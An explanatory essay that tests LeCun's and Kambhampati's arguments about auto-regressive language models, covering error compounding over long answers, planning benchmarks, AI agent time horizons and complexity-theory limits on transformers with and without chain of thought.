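# The limits of auto-regressive language models: planning, approximate retrieval and made-up content

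## What is an auto-regressive language model, and what is it said to be unable to do?

An auto-regressive language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, with each piece depending on all the text before it. ChatGPT and Gemini run on models of this kind. Their fluency surprised most of the field and started an argument about whether a system that produces text this way can plan or reason, and whether it will ever stop inventing facts. Two computer scientists made the best-known sceptical arguments. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, presented his argument in a LinkedIn post on 13 February 2023. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University came to his views through automated planning, the branch of AI that builds programs to find sequences of actions.

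### Writing one token at a time

The unit of text is the token, which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A model has a fixed list of possible tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for each one. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun explains that this is easy for words because there are finitely many of them, but that nobody knows how to do it for every possible next frame of a video.

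The probability of a whole text is the product of the step-by-step probabilities:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token, and the bar means "given". In a small example with invented numbers, the prompt (the text the user supplies) is "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in", and the continuation is "March 1932" followed by a full stop.

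| Text after the prompt so far | Next token | Probability | −ln of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | March | 0.4 | 0.916 |
| March | 1932 | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| March 1932 | . | 0.8 | 0.223 |

Multiplying gives 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.288, so this model puts the chance of exactly this continuation at about 29 per cent.

The model writes by sampling. It draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. One draw in ten after "March" produces something other than "1932", and if that is a wrong year, the remaining tokens have to fit it. The basic procedure doesn't go back to delete it or compare whole continuations. Suppose the other 0.6 of the first step's probability is on "the", after which "early" has 0.4 and "1930s" has 0.9. A program that always takes the most probable next token will write "the early 1930s", which has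 a probability of 0.216, and miss the more probable text in the table.

The essay *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* stresses that the same function runs at every step and that no hidden "mind state" persists between steps, so any strategy has to arise while the model computes the next token. This is not quite right, because models do reuse their internal results for earlier tokens. But those results depend only on the text so far, so earlier random choices still affect later steps only through the text.

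Next-token training sets the probabilities. The training program shows the model existing text, looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the model's parameters to raise it. This is meant to lower the total of the table's last column, which is 1.245 for the three tokens. If the model had given "1932" a probability of only 0.1, that token alone would have added 2.303 to the total. Training treats whatever the writer wrote as the right answer, so if a web page has 1923 by mistake, training on that page raises the probability of 1923.

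The formula is an identity of probability theory. Every distribution over texts factorises in this way, including the distribution of texts that a flawless planner would write, so writing one token at a time does not by itself prevent a model from planning. If these models have a limit, it must come from how they compute the probabilities, what they learn in training, or the lack of any search over whole answers.

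One addition to this basic method is the chain of thought, intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. Each token of it becomes input for the tokens after it, so the model can use partial results from a calculation in later steps.

A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more likely. In mathematics or programming, a program called a verifier can check the answer and determine the reward.

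Human feedback training uses people's ratings of a model's outputs to adjust it, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answers that raters preferred.

A model that has gone through all of this still emits one token, then the next.

### LeCun's post of February 2023

LeCun wrote his post less than three months after the release of ChatGPT, and part of it defends the work of his company, Meta. Meta had taken down Galactica, a language model for scientific literature, days after its launch because it generated falsehoods, according to AI Business's *WAICF '23* (2023). The article also reports on a keynote in Cannes, where LeCun compared chatbots with driver-assistance systems. He said writers should keep their hands on the keyboard, as drivers keep theirs on the wheel, because the output can be "pretty convincing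 nonsense".

The fuller version of the post, LeCun's *My unwavering opinion on current (auto-regressive) LLMs* (2023), has fourteen numbered points ("LLM" stands for large language model). The first five contain the main argument. LeCun says the models are useful as writing aids, but are "reactive" and don't plan or reason. He says they "make stuff up or retrieve stuff approximately", which human feedback can mitigate but not fix. He also says that better systems will come, and later adds that these will be factual, non-toxic and controllable, and will not be auto-regressive language models.

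He also makes an exception for computer code. He thinks language models write code much better than general text because the world a program manipulates is limited, discrete, deterministic and fully observable, and the real world is none of these.

The post puts "reactive" in quotation marks but doesn't define it. The word seems to mean that the model produces each token as an immediate response to the preceding text, without considering where the text is going. The post also gives few reasons for its claims. LeCun gave three a year later in the slides of a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024): the models perform a constant number of computational steps between input and output, they "can't plan their answer", and small errors multiply as an answer gets longer. He wrote that the last problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

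### Kambhampati's starting point

*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) reports that in the summer of 2022, Kambhampati's group tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on problems from the domains of the International Planning Competition, including Blocks World, in which the task is to restack toy blocks. The results contradicted anecdotes circulating at the time about the planning abilities of these models. The later GPT-4 scored 30 per cent in Blocks World, but its score collapsed when the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, a change that does not hinder ordinary planning software. Kambhampati concluded that the models work by approximate retrieval, meaning that they produce text that resembles stored patterns, without looking up an exact record or deriving the answer. He attributes this to next-token training and describes GPT-3.5, the model behind the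 first ChatGPT, as roughly a "3001-gram" model, one that predicts a token from the 3,000 before it.

LeCun cites the Kambhampati group's GPT-3 paper on a slide about the absence of planning, but he and Kambhampati disagree about the remedy. LeCun wants to replace the auto-regressive model at the centre of the system. Kambhampati would keep it to generate ideas and add an external verifier, which checks each candidate plan and sends back criticism until one passes. In LeCun's view, systems that generate many candidates and pick the best use only a very primitive form of search.

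LeCun's and Kambhampati's explanations are also less consistent with each other than the citation suggests. Blocks World is limited, discrete, deterministic and fully observable. LeCun gave these same properties as the reason language models do well at code, yet GPT-4 failed seven times in ten on Blocks World. These properties therefore cannot be enough for success. Familiarity with the material may matter as much, since Kambhampati partly attributes the quality of generated code to the quality of the public code in the training data.

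### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun still held the view in 2026, though he now credited the models with more abilities. His claims in a 2026 interview come closest to the 2023 list. As the Taiwanese site 鉅亨網 reported in *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM：無法通往AGI*, he said that chains of thought are not planning, that nobody can eradicate made-up content, and that human feedback training is a soft constraint that makes bad output less likely but cannot rule it out. In Seoul on 12 October he said that the next breakthrough would not come from language models, according to the Chinese site IT之家 in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). On 30 November the same site reported his argument that text alone will never produce human-level AI, in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). He reasoned that the 20 to 30 trillion tokens of public text come to about 100 terabytes, roughly what a child takes in by eye in four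 years. In 2023 LeCun had said the models were good for writing and "not much more", and his 2024 slides still listed "Reasoning, planning, math" among their weak points. By February 2026 he was calling them strong in code, mathematics and law, in a speech covered by the Hindustan Times in *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, and his case against them now rests more on the physical world.

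### Four claims to test

The second, third and fourth points of the post contain four separate claims, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Language models do not plan. Evidence of computation about later words, or reliable solutions to unfamiliar planning problems, would count against this.
2. They answer by approximate retrieval. If so, performance should drop when a problem keeps its logical structure but loses its familiar wording.
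3. They confabulate, which means that they present as fact fluent content that is false or unsupported. Most papers call this hallucination. Researchers can measure it on questions with known answers, provided that they also count how often a model declines to answer.
4. Human feedback reduces these failures and cannot remove them. A test has to compare models before and after such training and then ask whether the remaining errors have a floor.

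The post joins the second and third claims with "or", and they are easy to confuse. A model can retrieve approximately and still be right. For example, the opening year of a famous bridge appears in so many texts that a rough reconstruction will usually contain it. A model can also work out an answer step by step, make an arithmetic mistake and state a falsehood. Whether an answer is correct therefore doesn't settle whether the model retrieved it.

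Much of the fourth claim depends on what "fix" means. LeCun explains his pessimism to Manyika by saying that experts can supply good answers to common questions, but the possible questions are endless, so the system will eventually meet a rare one that its training did not cover and produce nonsense. This is an argument that correct answers cannot be guaranteed, but it doesn't establish how low the error rate can go. A user may care more about whether a model errs less often than a human expert than about whether it could ever err.

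### Three things called planning

The first claim needs the most care, because "planning" has at least three meanings in this debate.

Look-ahead is internal computation about later tokens that influences the token the model is writing now. Choosing between "a" and "an" calls for a little look-ahead, since the right article depends on the next word, and writing rhymed verse calls for more.

In the formal sense, solving a planning problem means finding a sequence of allowed actions that leads from a start state to a goal. Suppose block A sits on block B, and the goal is to have B on A. The hand moving the blocks must lift A, put it on the table, pick up B and set it on A. The hand must be empty before it picks up a block, and the block must have nothing on top of it. Because actions have preconditions like these, a list of sensible moves fails if they are in the wrong order. Kambhampati thinks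 many claims of planning ability overlook this. A model that gives good general advice about weddings has shown planning knowledge, but has not shown that it can produce a plan whose steps will execute without interfering with one another.

Deliberation means generating alternatives, evaluating them and revising the choice before committing to an answer. LeCun usually means a demanding version of this, in which the system predicts what each imagined action would do to the world and searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the desired state.

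Each of these can occur without the others. A model might settle on a rhyme word several tokens early and still be unable to restack five blocks. A student who has memorised the past papers can hand in correct solutions without deliberating over any of them. LeCun uses "plan" in more than one sense. Within one set of slides he writes that language models can't plan their answer, which is about text, and that any house cat can plan complex actions, which is about physical action. His claim also varies in strength. In *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* he grants that the models may manage planning and reasoning "in a very primitive way". Any success would refute the claim that models can't plan at all, but testing the weaker claim requires measuring how much they plan and how far that planning extends.

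### Present models and the method itself

The title of the 2023 post contains both "current" and "auto-regressive", and the post makes a claim about each. Its advice to use the models as writing aids applies to the products of February 2023. Its forecast that better systems will not be auto-regressive is about the method, regardless of who uses it or when. LeCun (2023) made the second kind of claim explicit in a post of 23 October, saying that bigger models and more data will not fix the limits on reasoning and planning.

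Test results settle a claim about particular models, but they soon become outdated. GPT-4's score of 30 per cent is very little evidence about a model from 2026. No number of failed tests can prove a claim about the auto-regressive method itself, because the next model may succeed. Such a claim needs an argument from the mathematics of the procedure or from what training can teach. A single auto-regressive model that plans reliably would disprove the claim that the method cannot plan.

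LeCun defines auto-regressive models narrowly. He tells Manyika that a "pure LLM" does no search, and that a system in which a language model proposes many candidates and a second network picks the best is no longer a pure LLM. This makes the claim that such models cannot deliberate nearly true by definition, since a system leaves the category as soon as it compares alternatives. Reasoning models are harder to classify, because they write a single stream of tokens and need no second network, yet the stream can contain rival solutions, objections and corrections. LeCun does not accept this as planning either. According to 鉅亨網, he holds that a chain of thought only compares which passage sounds more like a good plan, and never what the world would look like after the action.

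A fair test of the claim has to define "auto-regressive" in advance. The least ambiguous definition is based on how a model produces its output. A model is auto-regressive if it draws each token from a distribution that depends on the tokens before it, however it was trained. This definition includes reasoning models, so their successes count against the claim. If an outside program searches for or checks the answer, the credit should go to the model and program together. Kambhampati similarly credits the user when someone who knows the solution keeps prompting a model until it gets there. He compares the model to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic by picking up cues from its questioner.

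## Do small errors build up until long answers fail?

LeCun's argument about length is the most mathematical part of his case. On a slide from his Harvard lecture, LeCun defines e as the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. The text survives one token with probability 1 − e, so it survives n tokens with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.01, a 100-token answer is right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. For a 1,000-token answer, which is a page or two, the probability is about 0.004 per cent. Yet language models do write correct answers of that length. To get 90 per cent of 1,000-token answers right under this formula, a model would need an e of about one in 9,500. Either models make very few errors per token, or the formula leaves something out.

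### What the formula assumes

The argument that small errors build up assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one mistake doesn't make another more or less likely. Suppose instead that a model makes no errors on nine questions in ten and gets one token in ten wrong on the rest. Its average error rate is 0.01 per token, yet about 90 per cent of its 1,000-token answers are correct.

It also assumes a constant rate. An exact version drops both assumptions. Let eᵢ be the probability that token i takes the text outside the correct set, given that the text was still inside it. Then

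P(correct) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

As the answer gets longer, this product approaches zero only if the sum of the eᵢ grows without limit. If the error rate starts at 0.01 and falls smoothly, halving every 100 tokens, the probability of a correct answer levels off at about 23 per cent. The rate might fall like this when the hard choices come early, as in a proof where the steps are routine after the main idea, but it might also rise.

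The remaining assumptions are that one wrong token spoils the answer and that the text never recovers. LeCun draws the correct answers as a small part of a tree of all possible token sequences, whose branches never rejoin. But whether a wrong token takes the text out of the correct part depends on what counts as correct. The text "17 × 6 = 112. No, 102." contains a false statement but ends with the right answer. If only the final answer matters, that text never left the correct part, and e has to mean the rate of errors that the model never repairs, which may be far lower than the rate of wrong tokens.

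### What recovery does to the numbers

A simple model with two states, on track and off track, shows the effect of recovering from errors. At each token, text that is on track goes off with probability 0.01, and text that is off track gets back with probability 0.1. In the long run, text goes off track as often as it gets back. If p is the share of the time on track, then 0.01 × p = 0.1 × (1 − p), which gives p = 0.1/0.11, or about 91 per cent.

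| Tokens written | On track, no repair | On track, repair rate 0.01 | On track, repair rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 50% | 91% |

If there is any chance of repair, the probability settles above zero. The chance that the text contains no slip anywhere is still 0.004 per cent at 1,000 tokens, so repair helps only where a slip can be corrected later. The example also assumes that repair is equally likely however bad the errors are, and research on imitation gives a reason to doubt that.

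### Errors that lead into unfamiliar territory

Next-token training is a form of imitation learning, in which a learner copies what an expert did in the situations that the expert met. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed the worst case. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε in situations like those in its training. One error can take it somewhere the expert never went, where it has no examples to follow, and it may then get every remaining step wrong. In a task of T steps, an error at the start can ruin T steps, an error at the next step T − 1, and so on. The expected number of bad steps can therefore reach about

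ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2

For ε = 0.001 and T = 100 that is about 5 bad steps, against 0.1 if each error stayed isolated.

This is a better argument than LeCun's formula because it explains why recovery might fail. A program that learns to drive by copying careful drivers has seen few examples of a car half off the road. Text is a milder case because people sometimes correct themselves in writing. Published papers and textbooks, however, leave out most of the mistakes. The standard remedy is to train the learner in the situations its own errors produce, with an expert supplying the right action. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on text it wrote itself.

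*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster and colleagues, 2024) revised the older result by showing that errors need not grow with the square of the length when a learner copies an expert. The analysis covers learners that minimise the total of −ln of the probabilities they give to the expert's choices, as next-token training does, on tasks where the score for a whole attempt is bounded (for example, 1 for right and 0 for wrong). This training limits the difference between the learner's and the expert's distributions over complete sequences. If the probabilities they give to any set of complete answers differ by at most 2 percentage points, their rates of correct answers differ by at most 2 points, whether the answers have ten tokens or ten thousand. The guarantee requires a family of models that includes one matching the expert, and enough data to find it. Nobody can promise either for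 a real language model, so the theory allows long answers to be reliable but does not show that they are.

### Long tasks with the plan supplied

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same assumptions as LeCun and solve for task length. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it completes half the time has about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 per cent. An improvement of 0.9 percentage points, which looks negligible on a short test, therefore makes the longest task about ten times as long.

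They then tested whether the assumptions hold. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn it got one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. The test used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, answering without a chain of thought. Even the best of them fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns. At a constant 99 per cent per step, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, so the formula overestimated how well these models would do over many turns.

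To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of each model's earlier answers and varied the share of wrong ones. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat below its starting level, so length alone lowered accuracy. More wrong answers in the record lowered it further. Length had less effect on larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but they still made more mistakes when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They argue that next-token training rewards the most likely continuation of a text, and that a text full of wrong sums most likely continues with another wrong sum.

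The Qwen3 reasoning models did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have shifted them from continuing the text towards getting the answer right. Another possible explanation is that they ignored the wrong answers, since the set-up removes earlier chains of thought from the record and the models did not refer back to their previous answers. Cutting old turns out of the record helped ordinary models as well. Telling models to check their earlier work had mixed results, partly because they made arithmetic errors while checking.

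A further test gave models all the words at once and measured the longest list they could sum correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not sum more than six words. With one, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it was about one in 10,000 steps. These are models from 2025, and the task is artificial. Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in realistic settings, by reading annotated records of failed attempts on three tests of AI agents (models that act through software tools). They judged that between 20 and 48 per cent of the failures, depending on the test, resembled it. This estimate is rough because people can often disagree about which step in such tasks was wrong.

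### A million steps without an error

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a language model complete all of them without an error.

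They made a fresh call to the model for every move, giving it only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. *LEAD* (2026), which also uses the Tower of Hanoi, calls this approach atomic decomposition and says it prevents earlier errors from accumulating in the prompt, since the prompt contains no history. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small, non-reasoning OpenAI model. A program collected its answers to each step until one answer led every other by three votes. It discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because their reasoning was more often confused.

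If a single reply is right with probability p and competes with one wrong alternative, the right one wins by k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates of the order of one in a thousand for short replies. Putting p = 0.999 into their formula gives:

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a given move is wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
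|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes an error about a thousand times less likely, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Voting works only if errors differ from one reply to the next. They mostly did. In two separate passes over 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times. But in the full run, one step took 18 rounds to settle. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a step more than half the time, voting will select that answer. Sinha and colleagues also tried majority voting, on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, and gained little. One likely reason is that all the votes were based on the same record of earlier turns, including its errors.

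The experiment shows that a process built from unreliable auto-regressive calls can be reliable over a million steps. But the researchers supplied the strategy and a program counted the votes, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4.1 mini could do the same in one unbroken answer. It also provides little evidence about tasks that nobody knows how to split into small steps where matching answers can be counted.

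### Half-lives of AI agents

The main evidence on longer and more realistic work comes from METR, a research organisation that times people on software, security and machine learning tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that it has a 50% chance of completing. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give GPT-4's time horizon as 4 minutes.

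Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that METR's results roughly fit a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time. An agent with a half-life of h then completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/h), which is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. Doubling the length squares the success rate. Under this model, the horizon for 80 per cent success should be about a third of the horizon for 50 per cent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Success fell almost exponentially with task length for a given agent, but it fell more slowly with each generation of models, since horizons were doubling about every seven months.

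In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the constant rate and accepted Hamilton's (2026) finding that the risk of failure per minute falls during a task. Hamilton fitted the same data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), where s sets the time scale and k determines whether the risk per minute falls (k below 1), stays constant or rises. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, an agent completes 9 per cent of tasks eight times as long as its horizon, compared with 0.4 per cent under a constant risk, but only 84 per cent of tasks a tenth as long as its horizon, compared with 93 per cent.

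However, a falling curve does not show that agents become less likely to fail as they work. If an agent had a half-life of 10 minutes on half its tasks and 1,000 minutes on the others, its overall success rate would be 47 per cent at 100 minutes and still 44 per cent at 200, because almost all the remaining successes would come from the easier tasks. The risk of failure would seem to fall, although it would be constant within each task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of the kind METR fits can never rule out a risk that rises within each task. They can rule out a constant risk, but only if they fall steeply enough, and Zhao estimates that just one model in 20 in METR's newer data has a steep enough curve.

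Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83 per cent of cases all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome, against about 60 per cent if the runs were independent. The outcome therefore depends more on which task the agent gets than on bad luck along the way. Zhao's own analysis found no evidence that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. For the five strongest models in METR's older data it points to a rising risk, which would be consistent with self-conditioning, but in the newer data that result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint, AI assistants did much of the derivation, and the data cannot confirm its assumptions. Testing the same task at several lengths would give better evidence.

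METR's latest time horizons are long but uncertain. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, and a correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Horizons for high reliability are even less certain. Ord notes that the Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull curve's horizon for 99 per cent success is a twentieth as long.

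### The version that survives

LeCun's argument is defensible only when a task needs every step to be right and nothing detects and repairs errors. Success then falls roughly exponentially with length. It can fall faster without a chain of thought, because a model's mistakes make further mistakes more likely.

LeCun's stronger claim, that only a major redesign could fix the problem, does not follow from the formula. The error rate can vary in token-by-token generation, and a later token can correct an earlier one. GPT-5 and the Qwen3 reasoning models generate text in the same way as the models that failed within a few steps. The Tower of Hanoi result is weaker evidence against his claim, since he could fairly call the voting program a redesign.

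A model can recover from an error only if there is some sign of it. A model can check a sum by adding the numbers again, and an agent can run its code and read the error message. But a wrong date in a biography may produce no such sign, and the model may go on to defend it.

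## How much computation can a model do before each token?

On one of his Harvard slides, LeCun wrote that a model performs a constant number of steps between input and output, and concluded that it has "weak representational power". Kambhampati writes that principled reasoning often involves computationally hard inference or search. If both are right, a model cannot be solving such hard problems in its fixed number of steps, and its answers must come from somewhere else, such as approximate retrieval.

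### Why the depth is fixed

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that represent each token as a list of numbers and pass these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds a weighted mixture of earlier tokens' lists to each token's list, and a small network then transforms each list separately. The top layer's list for the last token determines the probabilities for the next token. Designers choose the number of layers before training, and every input goes through all of them, so an 80-layer model uses 80 layers for both "2 + 2 =" and the last line of a difficult proof.

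A longer prompt requires more arithmetic, because attention compares the last token with every earlier one. But these comparisons run in parallel, so a longer prompt doesn't increase the computation's depth, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another. This design lets hardware process all the tokens of a training text at once. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) suggest in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that any architecture this easy to run in parallel will have similar limits.

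### Shallow circuits

Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources they need. Its class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits, which are networks of simple gates, can solve in a fixed number of parallel rounds. The number of rounds is called the circuit's depth, and it stays the same however long the input is. The circuits use AND, OR, NOT and majority gates (a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1). The number of gates may grow with the input length n, but only polynomially, as n² or n³ does and 2ⁿ does not. Such circuits can still multiply long numbers or add up a long list of them.

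Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, if the precision of its internal numbers grows no faster than log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens. For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than any real model uses. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that with a fixed number of bits, the model can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class that has no majority gates. On long enough inputs, such a model cannot tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s.

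Merrill and Sabharwal's list of problems out of reach includes AI planning, but this is weaker support for LeCun than it seems. For planning in its most general form, the result needs no unproved assumption, but nobody knows an efficient program of any kind for it. The other problems on the list are out of reach only under unproved assumptions. For solving systems of linear equations, the assumption is that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) still describe this question as open in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. The result also concerns perfect solutions on inputs that grow without limit, so a transformer might solve every case of a practical size. It also does not cover models that read their own earlier output, as every chatbot does.

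### Rearranging five objects

Working out the result of a long list of shuffles of five objects seems to need more than a fixed depth of computation. Each shuffle consists of five numbers, one for each new place, giving the old place of the object that moves there.

| Shuffle | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 2 3 1 4 5 | B C A D E |
| 1 2 3 5 4 | B C A E D |
| 5 1 2 3 4 | D B C A E |

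The obvious method takes one step per shuffle. A faster method replaces two neighbouring shuffles with the single shuffle that has the same effect (the first two above equal 2 3 1 5 4). Many workers could combine the whole list in pairs at the same time, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand shuffles would take 10 rounds and a million would take 20, so any fixed number of rounds is too few for a long enough list. Nobody knows a method for five objects that needs only a fixed number of rounds, and most complexity theorists believe there is none. Addition is easier because the order of the numbers doesn't matter.

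The theorem is also of little use for judging what a model can do at realistic lengths, because 20 layers would be enough for a million shuffles if each layer did one round of pairing.

Training may not find such a method. Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on this task, with new examples at every step. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly about 20 per cent, the same as guessing one of five numbers. Models that wrote down the combined result after each shuffle solved the task well. Models that received the same partial results as training targets, but could not write them down and read them back, did worse. The extra information in training therefore does not fully explain the benefit of the chain of thought.

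### What written steps add

Each token of a chain of thought starts another pass through all the model's layers, so a chain of 10,000 tokens in an 80-layer model allows up to 800,000 layers of computation in sequence. Attention lets later passes use internal results from earlier ones, but each layer can use only what the layers below it produced. Only the written token carries information from the top layer back to the bottom, and one token from a list of 100,000 carries less than 17 bits.

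Li and colleagues proved that T written tokens are enough to reproduce any circuit with T gates, however deep. The model computes one gate per pass. Attention fetches the values of the gate's two inputs, the small network combines them, and the new token records the result for later gates to use.

How much a model gains from chain of thought depends on how much it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked this out for different lengths in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*.

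| Tokens written before the answer (input length n) | What a transformer can then compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can track, including the 120 possible orders of five objects |
| A polynomial number, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems in P |

A very short chain of thought adds so little because there are few possible chains. Ten tokens that can each be 0 or 1 can form only 1,024 chains, and a shallow circuit can check all of them at once and keep the consistent one.

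The proof for the last row has the transformer simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer has no tape, so each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the current symbol, the model adds up the past moves to get the machine's position, then looks up what the machine last wrote there.

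The construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified rescaling of the internal numbers. But Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary attention can imitate any Turing machine if their chain of thought can be any length. For an input of 1,000 tokens, however, n³ steps would require a billion passes through the model, and Merrill and Sabharwal themselves think that polynomially many passes through a large model are probably impractical.

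LeCun's premise is therefore correct for a single token, but his conclusion about representational power applies only to a model that must answer immediately. Merrill and Sabharwal had published their result five months before his lecture. A looped transformer can also get more steps without writing, by feeding its internal state through the same layers repeatedly. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looped transformers can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of iterations.

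### How simple the predictor can be

The transformer itself may not matter much. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, studied linear predictors, which only add up weighted inputs and choose the token with the highest score. A linear predictor cannot compute "exactly one of x and y is 1" in a single step. It can if it first writes an intermediate token z:

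z = 1 if x + y ≥ 2, otherwise 0

answer = 1 if x + y − 2z ≥ 1, otherwise 0

When x and y are both 1, z is 1 and the second sum is 0, so the answer is 0, which is correct. Malach proved that for any function a Turing machine can compute efficiently, there is a set of training texts from which a linear next-token predictor learns to approximate it. The texts have to show the intermediate steps. In an experiment, a 775-million-parameter network without attention learned to multiply four-digit numbers from worked examples, about as well as a 7-billion-parameter transformer that other researchers had trained for arithmetic.

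The small example also shows a weakness in the proof. It uses one rule for z and a different rule for the answer, and Malach's construction allows a new predictor at every step, but a real language model uses the same parameters throughout. Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026) removed this weakness in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* by proving that one artificial neuron, applied repeatedly with the same weights, can reproduce any circuit of s gates in a number of steps proportional to s². An earlier construction with a single reused predictor needed a number of steps that grew exponentially with the circuit's depth.

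The neuron's weights line up with different earlier tokens at each step, so a weight meant for one gate can interfere with another. Magen and colleagues avoid this by spacing the weights according to a Sidon set, a set of whole numbers in which every pair has a different difference (for example 1, 2, 5 and 7). The neuron needs about as many weights as the circuit has connections, and the input has to be re-encoded first. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that writing one token at a time restricts what a system can compute.

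### Texts that no compact model can continue

A standard auto-regressive model does only a polynomial amount of work to compute each next-token probability. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) show in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that this restricts what the model can represent, even with unlimited training. Some distributions over texts have next-token probabilities that take more work to compute, and no auto-regressive model can represent these distributions if its number of parameters grows at most polynomially with the length of the text. Like most results of this kind, this one relies on unproved but widely accepted assumptions about which problems are hard.

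Cao and Vempala (2025) give an example in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*. A simple program can choose two large prime numbers, multiply them and print "The prime factors of N are p and q", with the numbers filled in. This is easy for the program because it chose p and q before it calculated N. A model that writes from left to right must produce N first and then factor it, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that on ordinary computers when N has many hundreds of digits. The same information would be easy to write in the other order, as "p × q = N".

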